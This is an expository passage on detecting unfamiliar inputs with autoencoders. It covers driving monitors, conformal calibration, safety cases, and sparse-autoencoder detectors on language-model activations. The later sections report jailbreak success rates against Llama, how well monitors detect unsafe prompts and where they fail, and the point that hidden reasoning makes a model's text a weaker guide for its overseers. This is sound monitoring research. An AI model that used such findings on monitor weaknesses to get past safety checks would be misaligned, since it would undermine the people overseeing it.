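Averaging reconstruction errors over several frames helps because a change in the weather lasts longer than a flicker in a single frame. SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with its threshold. Suppose errors on familiar roads follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an unfamiliar road raises the mean to 1.3. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a monitor that uses single frames detects about 20 percent of the frames from that road. Averaging ten independent frames reduces the standard deviation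 to 0.063, and if the threshold is recomputed for the averages, the monitor detects about 99 percent.

However, successive video frames are far from independent. When a car waits at a traffic light, ten frames show nearly the same picture, so averaging them gains almost nothing. Averaging also hides brief events. An object that raises the error by 1, or five standard deviations, in a single frame raises the ten-frame average by only 0.1, which is below the new threshold. Longer averages delay the alarm, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 13 metres every second.

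### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is the general form of the earlier calculation that ranked a new error among 999 held-out ones. It limits false alarms, though not missed detections, without assuming that the errors follow a gamma or any other particular distribution. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the reconstruction errors of $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training. A new input with error $s$ gets the value

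$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$. With 999 held-out inputs, four of which have errors at least as high as the new one, $p$ is $5/1000 = 0.005$. If $\alpha$ is 1 percent, this raises an alarm.

If a familiar input and the held-out inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the probability of an alarm for that input is at most $\alpha$. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but video frames usually don't. A thousand frames from the same half-minute of driving show only one road in one kind of weather, so a developer should calibrate on frames from many separate drives.

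The guarantee also covers only the average false alarm rate over all inputs. If a tenth of the driving is at night and all the false alarms happen then, a rate of 1 percent overall means 10 percent at night. A strict limit requires a lot of data, because $p$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ held-out inputs. One false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second means an $\alpha$ of one in 108,000, so a monitor with fewer than 107,999 held-out inputs could never raise an alarm at that setting.

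### What happens after an alarm

The right threshold depends on what the system does after an alarm. Pomerleau's car slowed down or switched networks, and Richter and Roy's robot changed to a slower policy. In Stocco and colleagues' scheme, the human driver takes over or an automatic recovery brings the car to a safe state. They left more than four seconds for this and measured how many failures had a warning. They did not build the recovery, so they could not measure how many failures the warnings would have prevented.

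Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the expected harm it avoids outweighs the harm and disruption it causes. Slowing down slightly causes little disruption, so it may be worth doing even if only 8 percent of alarms are real. An emergency stop in fast traffic is itself dangerous, so it needs much stronger evidence. A system can therefore use two thresholds on the same score, a low one for slowing down and a higher one for stopping.

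In factories, an alarm can instead trigger a request for new training data. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, studied a network that predicts weld quality from electrical measurements. Labels are expensive because an inspector has to cut the weld open. The network was trained on joints in which two metal sheets overlap, then applied to T-shaped joints. In a simulated deployment with real welding data, new kinds of weld arrived in 53 stages. The system requested labels and retrained at only 17 of them, which reduced labelling by 68 percent. It performed worse at first, then about as well as a system that retrained at every stage.

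Their alarm used the probability that a second part of the network assigned to the sequence of codes, rather than reconstruction error. The autoencoder reproduced the T-joints well, but the classifier that used its codes did badly on them, so a low reconstruction error did not mean that the classifier's judgement was reliable.

The evidence for their preferred alarm is also weak. They rated detectors by a score that rises as the classifier's performance on unfamiliar data falls relative to its performance on familiar data. Equal performance on both gives 0.33. The sequence probability scored 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over five training runs, and reconstruction error scored 0.28. They did not compare the 17 retrainings with 17 at regular intervals, which might have worked as well.

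### Spacecraft and telescopes

*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, tests monitors on a simulated spacecraft that a network lands by firing its engines. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and delayed readings, each a third of the way into a 500-step flight. They compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight, so that detectors could not succeed just by recognising the late part of a flight.

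| | Autoencoder | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.705 (fifth of eight) | 0.874 |
| False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | 66.8% | 37.8% |
| Average delay before the first alarm, of 334 possible steps | 130 | 49 |

The autoencoder was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. A model that predicts the spacecraft's next state from its current state and the engine command had the highest AUROC. Unlike a monitor that checks only the position, it can detect when a familiar position follows from the wrong command. Delayed readings, for example, contain only positions that occur in normal flight. But this model was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score from held-out normal flights, and few faulty steps exceeded it.

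These results come from one simple simulation, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the benchmark. The labels mark when a fault is present, not when the landing goes wrong, so the benchmark doesn't test premise 5.

With some scientific instruments, nobody can directly test whether a network's output is accurate. For example, cosmologists train networks on simulated maps to estimate how much matter the universe contains. If the simulations use the wrong physics, the estimate for the real sky may be wrong, and there is no known correct answer to compare it with. One of the few checks available is to detect whether the real map differs from the simulated ones.

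In the contest that Dai and colleagues describe, the baseline autoencoder compresses maps of about 250,000 pixels to eight numbers. It detected an average of 13.1 percent of the maps with different physics over false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 5 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for random scores. A standard measure of how clumpy matter is at each scale detected 21.4 percent. Eight numbers are too few to encode the measurement noise in each pixel, so noise probably makes up much of the reconstruction error for familiar and unfamiliar maps alike.

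### What safety engineers and regulators ask for

Safety engineers usually justify a system with a safety case, a structured argument backed by documented evidence. Hodge and colleagues describe how a monitor fits into one. The developers first derive safety requirements for each learned component from the harm it could contribute to. Independent testers then check the component against these requirements before deployment. The case must also include evidence that the system will remain safe as its surroundings change. The monitor checks whether the assumptions made during design still hold. The developers must specify in advance what the system does after an alarm and how they will investigate and correct the cause. The required level of safety differs between industries and standards, and the review cites the view that current standards don't adequately address autonomous systems.

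The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on monitoring learned systems during operation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the guidance distinguishes three things to monitor: the input, the output, and the network's internal representation of the situation. Methods exist for the first two, such as checking that the aircraft is within its operational design domain and estimating how uncertain the output is. The paper describes a monitor for the third as still missing and proposes one. Under this proposal, a landing system should discard its estimate if the internal features it normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output's estimated uncertainty is low.

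The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", although Guérin and colleagues originally used the term for any input that the network gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about aircraft landing, keeps the original meaning and judges monitors by how well they anticipate errors. The two definitions can classify the same input differently, since a network may rely on its usual features and still misjudge the runway.

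Under the EASA scheme, a separate autoencoder is an input monitor, but it compares the input with the training data rather than the operational design domain. If the domain includes landings in snow and the training images don't, the autoencoder may raise an alarm in conditions the aircraft is supposed to handle. That alarm would help the developers by revealing a gap in the training data. Pomerleau's version reconstructs the image from the steering network's own hidden units, so it comes closer to monitoring the internal representation.

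## Sparse autoencoders and unfamiliar inputs to language models

The developers of a steering network can list what its training pictures showed, so they can tell that forks in the road were missing. Nobody can do this for a large language model, whose training data include much of the written record. Almost any text resembles something in that data, yet these models still fail on some inputs as if training had not prepared them. Researchers have begun trying to detect such inputs from the numbers a model computes as it processes text, using autoencoders whose code is wider than their own input.

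### What training covers

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They then train it further on a much smaller set of examples and exercises that shape its behaviour, for example by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An input can therefore be "covered by training" in several senses.

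Sometimes the text is unfamiliar, like a log file in a private format. In other cases the text is ordinary but the task is new. A model may predict the rules of a newly invented card game well, because they are in plain English, but still play badly. A situation can also be familiar from pre-training but missing from later training. For example, a model may have learned to refuse a certain request in plain conversations, and a user then makes the same request through a character in a detective story. Pre-training included many detective stories, but later training had no example of how to respond to such a request within one.

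This last gap matters because behaviour learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's text may therefore reveal less than it used to, which is a reason to monitor its internal computation directly.

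In many experiments, researchers avoid having to determine what the training data covered by choosing a reference set of inputs that the deployer accepts. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, defines out-of-distribution inputs as those that differ from this reference set, whether or not pre-training included similar ones. Under this definition, an alarm doesn't show that the training data lacked similar inputs, and the model may still handle an unfamiliar input correctly.

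### A wide code with few active units

In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each layer represents each token by 4,096 numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to copy such a list of activations $x$. The design that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) describe in *At the Edge of Understanding* computes a code $z$ and an output $\hat x$ as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz ,$$

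and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The last term is a penalty proportional to the sum of the code's values, which are never negative, and it drives most of them to zero. Each column of $D$ has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the codes tiny and the decoder weights large. Another design, the top-$k$ autoencoder, has no penalty but keeps only the $k$ largest values in each code and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to one recognisable concept, so that a token's activations are the sum of a few concepts.

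The code for Llama has 65,536 units, enough to copy any input, so the limit on activity has to prevent copying as a bottleneck would, which Baldi had suggested for wide layers. Suppose there are three activations, each with its own unit, and familiar inputs use only one at a time, with a value of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the best code for a value of 5 is 4.8.

| Activations | Error, top-1 | Error, with penalty | Active units, with penalty |
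|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,0,0)$, familiar | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| $(5,5,0)$, new | 25 | 0.08 | 2 |
| $(100,0,0)$, new | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

The top-1 network has a large error on the unfamiliar combination $(5,5,0)$. The network with the penalty has a small error on it but twice as many active units, so a detector should use the code as well as the error. Neither network has a large error on $(100,0,0)$, because sparsity limits how many directions an output can combine but not how far it can extend along each one.

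*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes for real models of 4,096 activations and 16,384 units, about 100 of them active. The possible outputs then form a vast number of flat pieces, each with about 100 dimensions. This resembles the union of groups that Yamaç and colleagues wanted an autoencoder to learn, although many of the pieces may correspond to combinations of active units that never occur in training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a quite different bottleneck for activations, with a written description as the code.

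### Detecting typos in a small model

Suresh and colleagues tested detection on a model whose training they controlled. They trained a small language model of the GPT-2 design, with 25 million weights, on simple stories without typos. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. To make unfamiliar inputs, they put one typo into some or all of the words without changing the text's length. When every word had a typo, nearly 30 percent more units became active than on clean text.

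Their novelty score adds the reconstruction error to a measure of how unusual the active units are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} .$$

Here $s$ is the median error in training and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which unit $i$ is active. A unit active on 1 percent of training examples has a weight of 4.6. In the example with three units, each is active a third of the time and has a weight of 0.69. The score is then 4.3 for $(5,0,0)$, 8.7 for $(5,5,0)$ and 70 for $(100,0,0)$, so it detects both new inputs. But a unit active more than half the time has a negative weight, so an extreme value of that unit would make an input look more familiar.

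The AUROCs for telling clean stories from stories with typos were:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Error and unusual units | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (the model's uncertainty) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

With a threshold two standard deviations above the average training score, the monitor accepted 97.7 percent of the clean samples and flagged 99.8 percent of the samples with typos in 80 percent of the words. The average score was also higher for Shakespeare (600) and modern poetry (558) than for the training stories (528). These results are for the combined score, so they don't show how much the reconstruction error contributed to detection.

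For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues reported average scores of 772 for clean stories and 859 for stories with typos in 80 percent of the words. The two sets of scores overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama had seen many typos in pre-training. There is therefore little direct evidence that a sparse autoencoder's error detects text missing from a large model's training, since the clearest figures come from a tiny model and one artificial kind of change.

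Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent when 5 percent of the words in the questions had a typo, and more units became active as typos increased. This supports premise 5 when comparing different levels of corruption. It doesn't show that, among equally corrupted questions, Llama tends to get the ones with higher scores wrong.

### Harmful requests as unfamiliar inputs

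Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it learned to refuse. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the content of jailbreaks is familiar from pre-training but may be under-represented in safety training. They ran 9,938 jailbreaks on Llama, and 4,571 succeeded. Of the 100 units most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in unsuccessful ones. Part of this difference is expected because the units were chosen for their correlation with success. A detector that used only the number of additional active units classified 67.8 percent of the prompts correctly, compared with 54 percent for always guessing failure. All the prompts were jailbreaks, so this test doesn't show whether the method can tell a jailbreak from an ordinary prompt.

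Chen and colleagues tried to detect unsafe inputs with scores fitted only to safe ones. They sorted the sparse codes of safe inputs into clusters by k-means. One of their scores keeps the units that are most often active and measures the distance from a new code to the centre of its cluster. The other adapts the autoencoder slightly to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error. They compared both with the Mahalanobis distance and with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of labelled safe and unsafe inputs. The AUROCs were:

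| Model | Distance between codes | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance | Linear probe (labelled data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

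On four of the six models, reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance score within 0.004 of each other, so the autoencoder adds almost nothing. It helps clearly on GPT-oss 20B and somewhat on the smallest model. The linear probe does much better than the other methods, but it needs labelled unsafe examples, and Chen and colleagues note that new kinds of attack keep appearing. Unsafe text is also common in pre-training data, so these scores measure how far an input departs from a safe reference, not whether similar text was missing from that data.

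For image classifiers, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the code of a new image with the average code of its predicted class, without using the reconstruction error. They averaged the results over several layers. On a vision transformer, the average AUROC for new kinds of image was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. On an older convolutional network, the lead was only 0.003. Adding intermediate layers also improved a nearest-neighbour detector, so part of the gain probably comes from using more layers.

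### Probability and distance without an autoencoder

A language model gives every text a probability, which provides a novelty score at no extra cost. The usual form is perplexity, which is high when the model finds the tokens of a text hard to predict. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares it with other scores on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Here familiar text is text from the model's own training collection. The AUROCs were:

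| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Covid texts | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical texts | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |

The paper's method, which uses attention to pool information across a text's tokens, has the best average, but plain perplexity nearly matches it on three of the five collections. A sparse autoencoder would have to beat perplexity on such a test to justify the extra computation.

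Scores based on activations can also succeed for the wrong reason. Saghir adapted a published score to the inputs of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and obtained an AUROC of 0.919 for spam messages. When he compared only spam and ordinary messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, because the score had mostly been detecting length. For jailbreaks, the same check lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455.

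Saghir then tested a distance score on nine features that describe how the activations change from layer to layer. With texts of similar length, it had an AUROC of 0.444 for hate speech, so hateful messages usually looked more familiar than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features. The features therefore contained useful information, but the distance ranked the messages backwards. The average squared distance of a group from the reference centre is

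$$\text{squared distance of the group's own centre} + \text{spread within the group}.$$

Suppose ordinary messages are centred on the reference with a spread of 9, while hateful ones are centred at a squared distance of 1 from it with a spread of 5. The average squared distance from the reference is then 6 for hateful messages and 9 for ordinary ones. Similarly, the house numbers that looked more familiar than the training photographs also varied less. Ironic tweets also reversed the expected order, with an AUROC of 0.435, but spam and jailbreaks did not.

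### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

The unreconstructed part of the activations, $x - Dz$, isn't zero even for familiar inputs. Some of it comes from the penalty, which makes every active unit fall short by $\lambda/2$. In the example, this shortfall was 0.2, which added 0.04 to the squared error. If the units' directions are at right angles, a token with 100 active units has a squared error of 4 from the penalty alone, and a token with 50 has a squared error of 2, even if the autoencoder has a unit for every concept in both.

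The remainder can include concepts for which the autoencoder has no unit, structure that a few added directions cannot express, and noise. Concepts without a unit may be common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. If a language model's activations behave similarly, an autoencoder can reconstruct them fairly well and still lack units for most of the concepts they contain.

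An average error this large also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to distinguish by their error. With 29 percent of the variance unexplained, an input of ordinary size for which the autoencoder outputs zero has about 3.4 times the average error. If only 1 percent were unexplained, its error would be 100 times the average.

The autoencoder also has its own training distribution, which may differ from the language model's. Suresh and colleagues used an autoencoder for Llama that was trained on chat conversations, while Llama was pre-trained on far more kinds of text. A page of legal prose might have a high error because such prose is rare in chats, even though Llama was trained on a great deal of it. Developers can check for this by measuring the error on several kinds of text that the language model is known to handle well. If the error is high on those too, the problem lies with the autoencoder.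 For the small model, Suresh and colleagues retrained the autoencoders from three random starting points and got nearly identical results, so an unlucky starting point probably doesn't explain them. But retraining can't reveal a gap in the data that all the autoencoders shared.

### Probes built on sparse codes

Other researchers have asked whether a classifier, or probe, that uses sparse codes keeps working when the data change. This tests generalisation rather than novelty detection, because the probe detects a particular property and does not flag unfamiliar inputs. If each unit tracked one concept in all contexts, probes on the codes should generalise better than probes on raw activations.

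*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse probes, which use a few autoencoder units, with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. It covered 113 classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma 2 9B. Eight tasks also had altered test data, such as text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generally performed better on the altered data. One task was to recognise sentences that mention a living room. The sparse probe for this task used eight units, including one that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the unit for living rooms raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024, so irrelevant units explained part of the probe's weakness.

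Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. Probes on sparse codes again did worse than linear probes on the activations. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

A change in the data can break a probe and still be easy to detect, so these failures aren't direct evidence against novelty detection. Typos, for example, activate extra units, which may mislead a probe, but those units also raise the novelty score. The failures do weaken the case for explaining an alarm by the names researchers give the active units, because a unit named after one concept may respond to something else in unfamiliar text.
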